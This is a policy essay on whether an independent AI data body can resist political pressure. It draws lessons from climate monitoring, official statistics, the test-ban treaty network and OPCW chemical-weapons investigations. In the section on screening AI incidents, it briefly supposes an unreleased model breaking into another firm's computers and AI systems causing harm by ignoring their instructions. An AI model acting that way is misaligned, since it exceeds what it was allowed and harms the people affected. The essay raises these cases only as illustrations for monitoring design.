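NOAA is an imperfect test of the insulation claim. Its monitoring laboratory belongs to an office that also studies the climate, and the administration was trying to cut both, along with laboratories that work on tornadoes and tsunamis. An agency that only took measurements might have attracted less hostility, but it might also have had less political support, because carbon dioxide readings benefit from sharing an agency with services that voters want. Brian Babin, the Republican who chairs the House science committee, objected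 to the 2027 request because it would end grants for extreme weather warnings, and he cited the 2025 floods in Texas. The international separation between WMO and the IPCC did not protect Mauna Loa, because its funding comes from the US government.

The record on membership gives more support to the insulation claim. In January 2026 the United States announced that it would leave the IPCC, but WMO was not on its list of organisations to leave. A few months earlier, a WMO spokeswoman had said that the US was still a very active member and needed other countries' observations. But the US had not paid its contributions for 2024 and 2025, according to Health Policy Watch's *WMO Calls for Countries to Ramp Up Early Warning Systems*. WMO cut its planned spending on staff by 7.2%.

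The Global Climate Observing System, which WMO co-sponsors, is in more danger. Its deputy chair, Peter Thorne, told the news agency AFP in November 2025 that it would close at the end of 2027 without new funds. He said the wider cuts were possibly the first "acute reversal" in Earth monitoring in his 30 years in the field. American weather balloon launches had already fallen by 13 to 16% for lack of staff, which made forecasts worse in Europe and perhaps Asia. The US also supplies about half of Argo, the network of floats that measures heat in the oceans. At the UN climate talks that month, UNFCCC's *Draft informal note on SBSTA agenda item 4 Research and systematic observation* (2025) recorded negotiators' concern about declining support for long-term observation.

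An AI data body would start with less protection than NOAA, because it would have no famous record going back to 1958 and no storm warnings to offer a sceptical legislator. Funding from many countries would help, provided the body could survive the loss of any one contributor.

### Access to the thing being measured

In 2008 the US embassy in Beijing installed a monitor for fine-particle air pollution and began publishing hourly readings, which often showed much worse pollution than the official reports. In 2012 a Chinese deputy environment minister demanded that foreign embassies stop publishing such data. The embassy continued, since China could not enter diplomatic premises to remove the monitor. By then China was starting to publish its own fine-particle readings. In March 2025 the US State Department stopped sharing its embassies' readings, citing a lack of funds.

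Few data bodies can take measurements inside a country without its cooperation, as an embassy can from its roof. WMO relies on each country to make observations on its own territory. The test-ban network has a similar weakness, and several Russian stations stopped sending it data in 2019. Carbon dioxide is easier to monitor without a country's cooperation because it mixes through the atmosphere. Readings at Mauna Loa represent the average state of the air over the northern hemisphere, so they include emissions from countries that report nothing.

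Governments can weaken a data body that relies on their reports by refusing to cooperate. In July 2026, the UN's AI panel reported that the United States controlled about three-quarters of the computing power behind the world's leading AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to The Next Web's *UN’s first global AI science panel warns...* (2026). If the US alone refused, the body would miss about three-quarters of that computing power. If China refused too, the body would cover about a tenth, even with full cooperation from everyone else.

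Either government could therefore badly damage the data by withdrawing, and it might never have to threaten this openly. Officials at the data body would know how much it depended on these two members, and might drop an awkward question from the annual survey before anyone complained. An outside observer would see good relations and regular publication, just as they would if the body were successfully insulated from political pressure.

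Companies also control much of the access. The UN panel found that AI developers still run many of the safety assessments of their own technology. The UK's AI Security Institute needed OpenAI's cooperation to test GPT-6.2 Astra before its release with the cyber safeguards off. A developer that disliked the results could offer less next time, perhaps a few days with the finished product instead of early access to a version without safeguards. A law could make access compulsory, but for most of the leading developers the relevant legislatures are again in the United States and China.

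### Dismissing or prosecuting the head

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics measures employment but does not advise the president on employment policy. On 1 August 2025 it reported that employers had added 73,000 jobs in July, and it lowered its earlier figures for May and June by a combined 258,000. The bureau routinely revises its figures because some employers return their survey forms late, though these revisions were unusually large. President Trump said without evidence that the numbers were rigged and dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day.

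The law gives the commissioner a four-year term "unless sooner removed", so it did little to protect McEntarfer. The bureau's internal procedures protected the figures better, because career staff compile them and the commissioner does not see them until they are final. The dismissal did not make the next report look better. Published on 5 September under an acting commissioner, it showed only 22,000 new jobs for August and revised June from a small gain to a loss of 13,000. The White House later withdrew its first nominee to replace McEntarfer, an economist at a conservative think tank who had criticised the bureau's methods. But every later commissioner will know that a bad month's figures can lead to dismissal.

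Greece treated its chief statistician worse. Andreas Georgiou took over the national statistics agency in 2010, after years of unreliable Greek figures had helped cause a debt crisis. That November the agency put the 2009 budget deficit at 15.4% of national income, up from an estimate of 13.6% in the spring. Part of the increase came from applying EU rules on which public companies count as part of the government. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, accepted the new figures. Greek critics said that Georgiou had inflated the deficit, which helped foreign lenders justify harsh spending cuts.

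Prosecutors pursued him for years on a charge of harming the state, which carried a possible life sentence, and the case did not end until 2019. Meanwhile, a court convicted him of a lesser offence, breach of duty, for sending the deficit figures to Eurostat without first letting his agency's board vote on them. He received a two-year suspended sentence. The European code of practice for statistics gives the head of a national office sole responsibility for deciding methods and the content and timing of releases, so the court had punished him for following the code. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights found that Greece had violated his right to a fair trial.

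Neither agency had offered an opinion on policy. Their figures alone caused trouble, because everyone already knew that a weak jobs report reflects badly on a president and that a larger deficit means deeper cuts. A count of AI chips could be just as sensitive if a treaty limited their number. The claim that separation insulates data collectors from political pressure is most plausible when the political implications of their figures are unclear, and a good assessment panel will make those implications clearer.

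### What protects official statistics

The UN Statistical Commission addressed this problem in 1994, when it adopted the Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics, which the General Assembly endorsed in 2014. Under the ten principles, statistical agencies choose their methods on strictly professional grounds, make their results available impartially, explain their sources and methods, and keep information about individual people and companies confidential. They may also comment when others misinterpret or misuse their figures. An AI data body would need the same right. It could then correct a minister who misquoted a test result, without giving its own view of the risk.

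No court or penalty enforces the principles, so they work mainly by making interference embarrassing. Fixed release dates help with this. If an agency announces in January that it will publish on the first Friday of each month, a minister cannot hold back a bad figure until after an election without everyone noticing. The US labour bureau still missed its release dates in autumn 2025, when a budget dispute shut down the government and the bureau stopped work for six weeks. It never produced an unemployment rate for October because nobody had carried out the household survey.

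A fixed term protects the head of an agency only if the law also limits the reasons for dismissal and gives the decision to someone other than the person the figures embarrass. An international data body could do this fairly easily by requiring a large majority of its members to approve any dismissal. Prosecution remains a risk. Georgiou had a fixed term and ran a legally independent agency, but his own country's courts still convicted him. Staff of an international body usually have legal immunity for their official work, but the national officials and company employees who supply its data do not.

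### Limits on the mandate

The most effective restriction may be one that governments set at the start. WMO's members approved the Global Greenhouse Gas Watch in 2023 to combine ground and satellite measurements. Its implementation plan (Carmichael, Peuch and colleagues, 2024, in *Global Greenhouse Gas Watch*) calls for monthly maps of how much carbon dioxide and methane each part of the Earth's surface gives off or absorbs. The first maps would use squares of one degree of latitude by one degree of longitude, so a country the size of Belgium would get about four squares.

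Like WMO's existing estimates, these maps could eventually contradict the emissions totals that countries calculate for the UN, mostly from records of fuel, farming and industry. At the UN climate talks in December 2023, governments welcomed the Watch cautiously, recognising that it was intended "to complement emission inventories" and noting that the reporting guidelines were those already adopted. The draft text from November 2025 repeats the reminder about the guidelines in its paragraph on observing emissions. Under this wording, the Watch can publish a map that contradicts a country's report, but the country does not have to change anything.

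This modesty also has a good scientific basis. The maps will show net flows, which combine emissions from people with what forests, soils and oceans release or absorb. Carmichael and colleagues acknowledge large uncertainties at regional scale and serious gaps in the tropics, in Africa and over the open oceans. If the Watch claimed to audit Brazil's emissions today, it would often be wrong. Under the plan, further research is expected to separate human emissions from natural ones. If the method becomes reliable, governments will have to decide whether "complement" still describes the Watch's job.

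They have at least agreed to an open record. The plan expects the data to be free for anyone to use, so a university could make the comparison that the Watch does not make. Health Policy Watch reported that at a WMO meeting in October 2025 the US tried to remove a reference to the Paris Agreement from an important document on greenhouse gas emissions, but other countries resisted and the reference stayed. The US could have done far more harm by withdrawing satellites, and the administration had proposed shutting down two NASA instruments that measure carbon dioxide from orbit.

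Mandates for AI testing have already changed with politics. In February 2025 the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The US renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. Such changes leave an institute's earlier results intact, but a later assessor who wants five years of comparable figures on a dropped topic will not have them.

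### Control over publication

A government may be able to block the publication of data even when it cannot stop their collection. In June 2025 NOAA announced that, at the end of the month, researchers would lose data from three satellites used to monitor hurricanes. Eos reported that on the last day of June NOAA extended access to the end of July, which still left forecasters uncertain about the busiest part of the hurricane season. That spring NOAA had also stopped updating its database of weather disasters that cost at least a billion dollars each. Climate Central, a non-profit research group, hired the scientist who had run the database and revived it in October.

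Argentina published false inflation figures for years after its government replaced the official in charge of the consumer price index in 2007. Official inflation in those years ran at less than half of most private estimates, and the economist Alberto Cavallo found the same gap using prices he collected from supermarket websites. The government fined private economists who published their own estimates. In 2013 the International Monetary Fund censured Argentina over its data, but credible official figures did not return until 2016, under a new government.

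An assessment panel could not have fixed Argentina's index by interpreting it more carefully. The outsiders succeeded because they could check prices in any shop. The equivalent evidence about AI is often in a private data centre or an unreleased model, where outsiders cannot inspect it. If a developer insists on approving test results before publication, the data body should publish that condition next to the results and note any test the developer withheld.

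### Second records and other defenders

Congress, other countries and private groups have so far prevented most of the damage that the US budget proposals threatened. Scripps and NOAA also keep separate carbon dioxide records at Mauna Loa. For May 2026, Scripps reported 432.0 parts per million and NOAA 432.3, and both found a rise of 1.8 over the previous year, according to UC San Diego's *Annual Carbon Dioxide Peak Reaches 432 Parts per Million* (2026). Anyone who tampered with one record would have to explain why it no longer matched the other, or the records from stations from the Arctic to the South Pole, which show the same trend.

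The EU's climate service, Copernicus, uses American data in its reports. In January 2026 the head of the European centre that runs it said he had seen "no operational impact" from the announced cuts, according to AFP's *US cuts in funding risk climate research 'blind' spots* (2026). He spoke before the White House delayed the Boulder laboratory's money, but his remark suggests that a year of threats had changed little in practice. Published data are also very hard to withdraw, since researchers around the world hold copies.

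The backup is weaker than the number of networks suggests, because many of them depend on the same American data and calibration. Ralph Keeling told Space Daily that the newer efforts were planned on the assumption that the Scripps and NOAA record would be there. Satellites give fine detail but need ground measurements to check them against, and a former head of NOAA called the Boulder laboratory the "gold standard" for calibration. Thorne estimated that Europe would need at least 10 to 15 years to replace the threatened NASA satellites, and copies of old data cannot replace the measurements missed in that time.

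Whether a legislature can defend a data body also depends on the country. Congress could overrule the White House because the US constitution gives it control of spending, and even then the White House delayed the money. China has no legislature that would defy its leadership to save a chip registry. An AI data body would therefore need to rely more on second records than the climate network does, and how much they could help depends on what it measures. Outsiders can check a reported data centre against satellite images and its power supply. They can also repeat a test on any model whose weights, the numbers that make it work, are free to download. For a closed model they need the developer's permission, so the developer could cut off five institutes testing the same model on the same day.

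## Reporting facts and leaving the verdict to others: nuclear tests and chemical weapons

Two arms control organisations have collected evidence that could embarrass powerful governments while leaving the judgement to others. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna monitors the world for nuclear explosions and lets states decide what it has detected. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague investigated for several years whether anyone had used chemical weapons in Syria, but was not allowed to say who was responsible. The OPCW's members gave it the power to assign blame in 2018, while the CTBTO still leaves the judgement to states.

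### The test-ban data centre

The 1996 test ban treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. It has not entered into force, because nine countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Its monitoring network operates provisionally anyway, and by February 2026 it had 307 of its planned 337 facilities. These detect shock waves in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-pitched sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases.

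Under paragraphs 16 to 21 of the *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty*, the stations send their readings to the International Data Centre, a part of the CTBTO, where computers look for signals and work out which ones came from the same event. According to the CTBTO's *International Data Centre*, governments receive automatic lists one, four and six hours after an event and, within two days, a bulletin checked by analysts. Under paragraph 18, the centre must give the uncertainty of its estimates for each event. Radioactive particles can take weeks to drift to a station, but they matter because shock waves alone cannot show whether an explosion was nuclear or chemical.

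The centre also applies rules to screen out events that look like earthquakes, mining blasts or other non-nuclear activity. For example, nobody can bury a bomb 50 kilometres down, so an event at that depth must be natural. The centre publishes a score for how well each event meets the screening criteria, and it can add regional criteria because shock waves travel differently through different rock. An event that stays on the list is unexplained, but that does not mean the centre suspects a bomb.

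Under paragraph 17, the treaty's members must approve the initial screening rules, and the centre is expected to improve them with experience. Any member can request a special study under paragraph 19, but only to refine the measurements. Paragraph 20 gives all members equal access to the data, raw or processed.

Under paragraph 21, a government that wants a stricter test can give the centre its own screening rule, and the centre will run it automatically and free of charge. The results count as that government's product, so the centre does not have to endorse them.

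The centre's products are "without prejudice to final judgements with regard to the nature of any event". States make those judgements, and no assessment panel advises them, so in practice each government has to assess the evidence itself. Some have excellent seismologists, while others rely on software and training from the CTBTO.

This arrangement works well for large explosions. The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, and since North Korea had announced them, there was little to dispute.

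### The signal of 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China was also preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons (Michigan Public, 2026). He said China hid its tests by "decoupling", or setting off the device in a large underground cavity so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock.

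China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for American testing (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). President Trump had announced the previous October that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries.

Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's head, responded the same day in a statement from the CTBTO (2026). He said the network could detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. It had detected no event at the time in question "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion", and more detailed analysis had not changed that.

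Eleven days later Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave more details. A Kazakh station in the CTBTO's network, about 720 kilometres from China's Lop Nur test site, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75. Yeaw said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion, according to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*.

In another statement that day, Floyd said the network had detected two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart (CTBTO, 2026). Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and the CTBTO could not assess their cause with confidence "with this data alone". He added that the treaty provides ways to investigate smaller explosions, but only after it enters into force.

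Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, found it unclear why Floyd's 6 February statement had not mentioned the two events. Floyd may have meant only that nothing had looked like a test of the size the network is built to identify, but readers could easily take his statement as a finding that no test had taken place. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, quoted it to support their own conclusion that they had found no sign of a test.

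If the CTBTO cannot tell what caused the two events, it cannot rule out a small test. The statement of 17 February is therefore a better model for a data body. In it, Floyd gave only the time and approximate location of the events and the limits of the network.

The screening rules seem to have played no part, because the events were too small to reach that stage. The seismologist Ivan Kitov found only one event on 22 June in the centre's reviewed bulletin for the region. It had a magnitude of 3.87 and came more than an hour after the disputed signal. In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, Kitov (2026) estimates that the bulletin is complete there only from about magnitude 4. Ground movement at magnitude 2.75 is roughly 18 times weaker than at magnitude 4.

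Kitov then searched three days of the network's recordings for signals shaped like those of known past events. He found 30 candidate events, 12 of them on 22 June. No analyst had yet reviewed them, but their timing suggested that most came from open-pit mines and other industry. In earlier trials, the method had increased the number of events in the bulletin by 50 to 70%. The centre could therefore report much smaller events than it does now, but it would also have to explain many more mining blasts.

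### What independent experts could tell

NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that watches for nuclear tests, also found a small signal from the Lop Nur region. The signal's compressional waves, which push and pull the rock, were strong compared with its shear waves, which move the rock from side to side. Explosions often produce this pattern, but natural earthquakes can too, especially when only one good station has recorded them. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute a test. Its head of seismology, Ben Dando, said he would not call the evidence strong or conclusive (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*).

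Even the location is uncertain. Yeaw placed the event at the test site, but Osugi puts the coordinates Floyd published well over 100 kilometres from it. NORSAR warned that nobody could locate the event precisely.

A German analyst, Philipp Rombach, took the American claim more seriously. He argues in *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026) that the two signals fit a decoupled explosion followed by the collapse of the cavity. This is a reasonable explanation for a pair of signals, but the explosion and the collapse would happen in the same place, and Floyd's two sets of coordinates are about 60 kilometres apart. If accurate, the coordinates would rule out his explanation, but it may not be possible to locate the events that precisely from a weak signal.

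The estimated size of the explosion, if there was one, depends on assumptions about the cavity. According to Osugi, NORSAR estimated the equivalent of 3 to 15 tonnes of TNT, and Rombach gives the US estimate as 10 tonnes. Liang cites a 2012 study by the US National Academies, which found that a cavity in rock could make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller. The largest reduction on record was by a factor of 70, in salt.

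| Apparent yield | True yield with no cavity | With a cavity in rock | With a cavity in salt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tonnes | 3 tonnes | 60 to 120 tonnes | 210 tonnes |
| 10 tonnes | 10 tonnes | 200 to 400 tonnes | 700 tonnes |
| 15 tonnes | 15 tonnes | 300 to 600 tonnes | 1,050 tonnes |

Rombach argues that an explosion of 200 to 400 tonnes was probably nuclear, since the chemical explosions that the treaty allows in weapons research are smaller. But that estimate assumes the explosion took place in a cavity, which is part of what the United States needs to prove. Without a cavity, the signal would match an explosion of 10 tonnes, and could have come from an ordinary chemical blast or a small earthquake. The experts also disagree about the geology. Liang writes that China's past tests at Lop Nur were in granite and other rock, while Rodgers and Bermudez think the salt lake there suits decoupling.

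Other evidence has not helped much. Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of one tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change, but the site is large and an underground test might leave nothing visible. Detecting radioactive material would be direct evidence. As of March, Osugi knew of no announcement that anyone had done so. Yeaw would not tell Brumfiel whether the United States had other intelligence.

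The CTBTO's data established that the ground shook very weakly at 09:18 universal time. The Americans based their public case on data from an international station, and the Chinese foreign ministry attacked their motives but did not dispute the recording. The cause, exact location and true size of the event remained unresolved. In October 2026, Daryl Kimball still described the data as inconclusive in Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). A few days earlier, the US government had set off chemical explosives underground to get better at detecting small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026).

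An assessment panel could have estimated the probability of a test and explained its reasoning, which would have helped countries without their own seismologists, but it could not have supplied the missing evidence. The treaty provides for on-site inspections to look for such evidence, which will be possible only once the treaty is in force. Even then, at least 30 of the 51 states on its executive council would have to approve each inspection.

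A panel would also have needed to know what counts as a test. The Arms Control Association says the five main nuclear powers all understand the ban to cover any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction, but Rodgers and Bermudez say countries have never agreed on a definition. A data body could measure an explosion perfectly without resolving that disagreement.

### Russian stations that went silent

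On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a Russian naval test range near the village of Nyonoksa killed at least five people and briefly raised radiation levels nearby. Many analysts suspected an accident with a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Two days later the two nearest radiation stations in the CTBTO's network stopped sending data, and two more stopped on 13 August, according to VOA. Bushuev and Lasica (2019), in *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?*, put the total at five. Russia's defence ministry ran the stations with CTBTO funding.

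Russia first blamed a communications fault. Then its deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that sharing the data was "entirely voluntary" and that the accident was none of the CTBTO's business, Euronews (2019) reported. A CTBTO spokesperson confirmed to ABC News that sharing was voluntary. Ryabkov's other point had some force too, since the CTBTO's job is to detect nuclear tests and nobody thought this was one. An instrument that can detect a bomb will also detect some military accidents, so a country may want to switch it off for reasons unrelated to the treaty.

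By 20 August two of the stations were back and sending the missing data, according to RFE/RL's *Silence At Russian Nuclear-Monitoring Stations Fuels Fears Over Extent Of Deadly Blast*. Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, praised the Russian operators for their "excellent cooperation", perhaps out of tact, because he needed the data more than an apology.

Zerbo had also published a map of where the radioactive plume might have gone. Outside experts compared it with the list of stations that had stopped reporting and noticed that these were the ones most likely to detect the plume. They could see this pattern without the CTBTO having to accuse Russia of anything. They suspected a deliberate shutdown, though nobody proved it.

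The stations stopped sending data even though the CTBTO leaves every judgement to states. Ryabkov did not complain of bias in its analysis. Radiation readings can help experts identify what kind of nuclear accident has happened, so a government with something to hide will worry about them no matter who interprets them. Separating data collection from assessment gives a data body little protection when a government wants to keep the measurements themselves secret.

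### Chemical weapons in Syria

Investigating chemical attacks involves much more human judgement than recording earthquakes. After reports of chlorine attacks in Syria, the OPCW set up a Fact-Finding Mission in April 2014. Its members interviewed witnesses, collected samples and had laboratories test them. They could say whether someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, but not who had done it.

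In August 2015 the UN Security Council created a separate body, the Joint Investigative Mechanism of the UN and the OPCW, to answer that question. For two years, the arrangement for investigating attacks in Syria was therefore close to the two-institution proposal. In 2016 the joint body blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and the Islamic State group for an attack with mustard agent.

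Russia, Syria's ally, had voted to create the joint body but later opposed it. In April 2017 an attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed dozens of people, and the Fact-Finding Mission reported that the weapon was sarin or a similar substance. Russia vetoed a renewal of the joint body's mandate two days before the body published its own report, which blamed the Syrian government for the attack. Russia vetoed two more attempts at renewal in November, and the mandate expired.

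| Date | Proposal | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2015 | Security Council creates the joint body | 15 | 0 | 0 | Adopted |
| 24 October 2017 | Renew it for a year | 11 | 2 | 2 | Vetoed by Russia |
| 16 November 2017 | Renew it for a year | 11 | 2 | 2 | Vetoed by Russia |
| 17 November 2017 | Extend it for 30 days | 12 | 2 | 1 | Vetoed by Russia |
| 27 June 2018 | OPCW members let the OPCW identify perpetrators | 82 | 24 | Not counted in the result | Adopted |

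The Fact-Finding Mission survived, although Russia had criticised its methods, including its failure to visit Khan Shaykhun. This is good evidence for the insulation claim, because a government destroyed the body that assigned blame while the body that collected the facts kept working. But the Mission also survived because, unlike the joint body, it did not need the Security Council's approval to continue.

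The June 2018 vote avoided the veto by moving the decision to the OPCW's members, where a two-thirds majority of those voting was enough. The OPCW then set up an Investigation and Identification Team to name the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. Russia argued that the OPCW had no legal right to do this. That November, the opponents voted against the budget that would fund the team and lost 99 to 27. Separate teams within the OPCW now handled fact-finding and attribution.

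### The dispute over Douma

On 7 April 2018, dozens of people died in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus, in what appeared to be a chemical attack. The United States, Britain and France blamed the Syrian government and bombed Syrian targets a week later, before the fact-finders reached the site on 21 April.

The mission's final report, published in March 2019, found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical containing reactive chlorine, probably chlorine gas. Inspectors had examined two yellow gas cylinders, one on a roof terrace and the other on a bed in an apartment, below a hole in the ceiling. According to engineering studies in the report, the damage was consistent with cylinders falling from above.

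The mission had no power to assign blame, but it came close to doing so with this finding. The rebels had no aircraft, so if the cylinders had fallen from the sky, the Syrian government or its allies had dropped them. But the rebels might have staged the scene if someone had carried the cylinders in by hand.

In May 2019 an internal assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW engineer, leaked. Henderson thought it more likely that someone had placed both cylinders by hand. That November WikiLeaks published an email from another inspector, who complained that an edited draft of the mission's interim report misrepresented the evidence. Russia arranged an informal Security Council meeting in January 2020, at which Henderson spoke by video. Critics who believed that rebels had staged the attack could now cite both inspectors.

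The OPCW's director-general, Fernando Arias, first replied that Henderson's assessment pointed towards attribution and so fell outside the mission's mandate. He said Henderson had been told to give it to the new identification team. This defence was awkward because the engineering studies in the official report pointed just as clearly towards attribution, but to the opposing side.

Arias gave a fuller reply in February 2020, after outside investigators had looked into the leaks. He said Henderson had never belonged to the mission and played only a minor supporting role. The other inspector had left in August 2018, before most of the analysis. Arias said the two men "could not accept that their views were not backed by evidence", and he stood by the report. But the investigators had examined breaches of confidentiality and had not redone the science, so the reply did little to satisfy the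 critics.

In January 2023, the identification team reported reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the two cylinders, killing 43 people whom the team could name. The team had considered and rejected the theory that someone staged the attack. Its investigation was much broader than Henderson's assessment and its conclusion is better supported, but Russia and the Syrian government of the time rejected that conclusion.

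For almost four years before that, the fact-finders' report was the OPCW's only full account of Douma. Anyone who wanted to contest the blame had to dispute the report's factual findings, and people did so despite the limits on the mission's mandate.

### Where the pressure went

The test-ban case offers some support for the insulation claim. The CTBTO's network kept running throughout the dispute over Lop Nur, and both the American government and its critics relied on the network's data. But journalists asked the CTBTO for a verdict, and one loosely worded answer came close to giving one. Rombach notes that in August 2026 the United States had still not paid its contribution for the year. There is no sign that Floyd's statements were the reason, since the country was also behind on payments to other UN bodies.

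As for the displacement claim, the argument over interpretation moved to governments, research institutes and the press because there was no panel to receive it, and none of them had the authority to settle it. Governments could cite Yeaw to support the accusation or NORSAR's doubts to reject it, depending on what they wanted to believe.

In Syria, the pressure at first shifted in line with the displacement claim. The joint body took on the job of assigning blame, and Russia shut the body down. After that, the dispute over Douma centered on the fact-finders.

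The difference between the two organisations' records is partly due to their methods. The CTBTO gives every member the raw data, so a sceptic can redo the analysis, as Kitov did. The OPCW had to protect witnesses and confidential evidence, and it published one agreed report. When that report left out a colleague's view, outsiders could easily suspect a cover-up. A data body that cannot release its evidence should at least publish serious internal disagreements and explain why it rejected the minority view.

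The CTBTO also had the easier case, because a weak tremor in western China could have several causes. But the position of a gas cylinder in Douma had obvious political implications, as did the size of Greece's deficit.

### A screening rule for AI incidents

Many AI incidents will be more like Douma. If a data body records that a particular company's unreleased model broke into another firm's computers, everyone will know which company to blame. Leaving out the model's name would make the record nearly useless. The data body could still avoid judging whether the company was careless or whether the model had followed its instructions. Even then, it should expect the company to dispute the recorded facts.

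A screening rule would be more useful for events whose cause is unclear, such as a power cut that may have involved an AI system. The rule should follow the test-ban model and remove events with an ordinary explanation. If the logs show that a transformer failed before any AI system acted, the data body can screen the event out. If an AI system changed the settings a minute before the failure, the event stays on the list. An event should also stay on the list, with a separate label, when the operator has refused to provide the logs, because otherwise companies could clear themselves by keeping poor records.

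Most of the incidents that remain after screening may still have ordinary causes, though people will be tempted to treat them all as AI failures. Suppose that in one year there are 10,000 incidents with ordinary causes and 10 in which an AI system caused harm by ignoring its instructions. A very good rule might screen out 99% of the ordinary incidents and keep 9 of the 10 AI cases. The list would then contain 109 incidents, and about one in twelve would be an AI case. This is why the test-ban centre publishes a score for each event instead of calling it suspicious.

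The test-ban rules also rest on long experience. Countries carried out more than 2,000 nuclear explosions before and after the treaty, and seismologists have recorded vast numbers of earthquakes for comparison. Nobody has a comparable collection of AI incidents with known causes, and AI systems change much faster than geology, so the first rules for AI would often be wrong. A data body should therefore keep the original records, number each version of its rules, and apply new versions to old events. Kitov could re-examine the data from June 2020 only because the CTBTO had kept the recordings.

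An AI data body should also state what it is likely to miss. The 500-tonne figure let everyone judge how much weight to give a lack of CTBTO reports about smaller explosions. An AI data body has no single equivalent figure, but it could list the countries and companies that do not report to it and the types of harm that its sources rarely pick up. Like the CTBTO, it should publish a notice whenever a source stops sending data.

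Governments will disagree about the rules, because a small change in wording could remove a whole class of incidents from the list. Under paragraph 21, they could still use the same records. The EU could ask the data body to apply a broad definition of a serious incident, and the United States could ask for a narrow one. Each would get its own list and take responsibility for it. The agreed rule would still matter most, because newspapers would quote the list it produced, and governments would probably argue most over that rule.

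## How governments contest the conclusions of the IPCC

If the displacement claim is right, the IPCC should be under a lot of political pressure. Its member governments control its budget, its timetable and the wording of the summaries that most officials and journalists read.

### From outline to accepted report

In each IPCC cycle, three working groups produce the main reports, which cover physical science, impacts and adaptation, and mitigation (limiting climate change, mainly by cutting emissions). A synthesis report then combines them. Governments can act at almost every step, but their formal powers vary by step.

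| Step | Who does the work | What governments can do |
|---|---|---|
| Election of leaders | Member governments | Nominate and vote |
| Outline | Experts propose the chapters and topics | Amend the outline and agree it by consensus |
| Choice of authors | The elected scientists who lead each working group | Nominate candidates |
| First draft | Authors write, outside experts review | Nothing formally |
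| Second draft | Authors revise, experts and governments review | Send written comments |
| Final draft | Authors revise again | Comment on the summary for policymakers |
| Approval of the summary | Governments and authors meet in a closed session | Object to any sentence |
| Acceptance of the full report | Governments | Accept it as a whole, without editing the chapters |

Governments have fought over the IPCC's leadership. In 2002 the United States declined to support a second term for the chair, the atmospheric scientist Robert Watson. An ExxonMobil lobbyist had raised his removal with the White House the year before. Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian engineer and economist, beat Watson by 76 votes to 49.

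The outline of an IPCC report, like the list of tests in AI monitoring, matters because it fixes the questions that the authors have to answer. Governments agreed the outlines for the current seventh cycle in Hangzhou in February 2025, at a session that closed more than 30 hours late, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025). The bulletin's reporters attend the closed sessions. In Lima that October, governments considered the outline of a report on how countries should count removals of carbon dioxide. Some delegates resisted a proposed volume on removing it directly from oceans and other waters because they doubted that the technology was effective, legal or safe for the environment. Governments settled the outline by agreeing to hold an expert meeting on the technology, and the IPCC (2025) announced that they had agreed on the report's "scientific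 content".

Written comments give governments less power, because authors must consider each comment but can reject it. In 2021 Greenpeace's investigative unit, Unearthed, obtained comments on a draft of the sixth mitigation report and shared them with the BBC. A Saudi official wanted the authors to delete phrases about the need for urgent action. Brazil and Argentina objected to passages on eating less meat. The IPCC publishes such comments, with the authors' replies, once a report is finished, so the leak mainly made them public sooner.

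Governments have the most power at the approval session, where delegates and authors go through the summary line by line. One delegation can hold up a sentence for hours, but the authors can reject a change that the chapters do not support. If delegates and authors cannot find wording that everyone accepts, they usually cut the passage, although the IPCC's rules allow it to record differing views instead.

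Acceptance is a much weaker form of control. Under the IPCC's procedures, it means the full report gives a comprehensive, objective and balanced view, although governments have not discussed it line by line. Chapter authors may then have to edit their text to make it consistent with the approved summary. In 1996, a bitter dispute broke out over revisions that Benjamin Santer, the lead author of a chapter on the causes of warming, had made after the approval session in Madrid. Frederick Seitz, a physicist and prominent climate sceptic, accused the IPCC of corrupting the review process, while Santer and the IPCC's leaders said he had followed its rules.

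### What changes between draft and approval

*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) is the most thorough count of the changes made to these summaries during government review and approval. It compares drafts from the fifth assessment, completed in 2014, with the versions that governments approved. The text grew by 17 to 53%, except for politically sensitive passages on which governments failed to agree, which got shorter. By several measures, the finished summaries were about as easy to read as other professional summaries.

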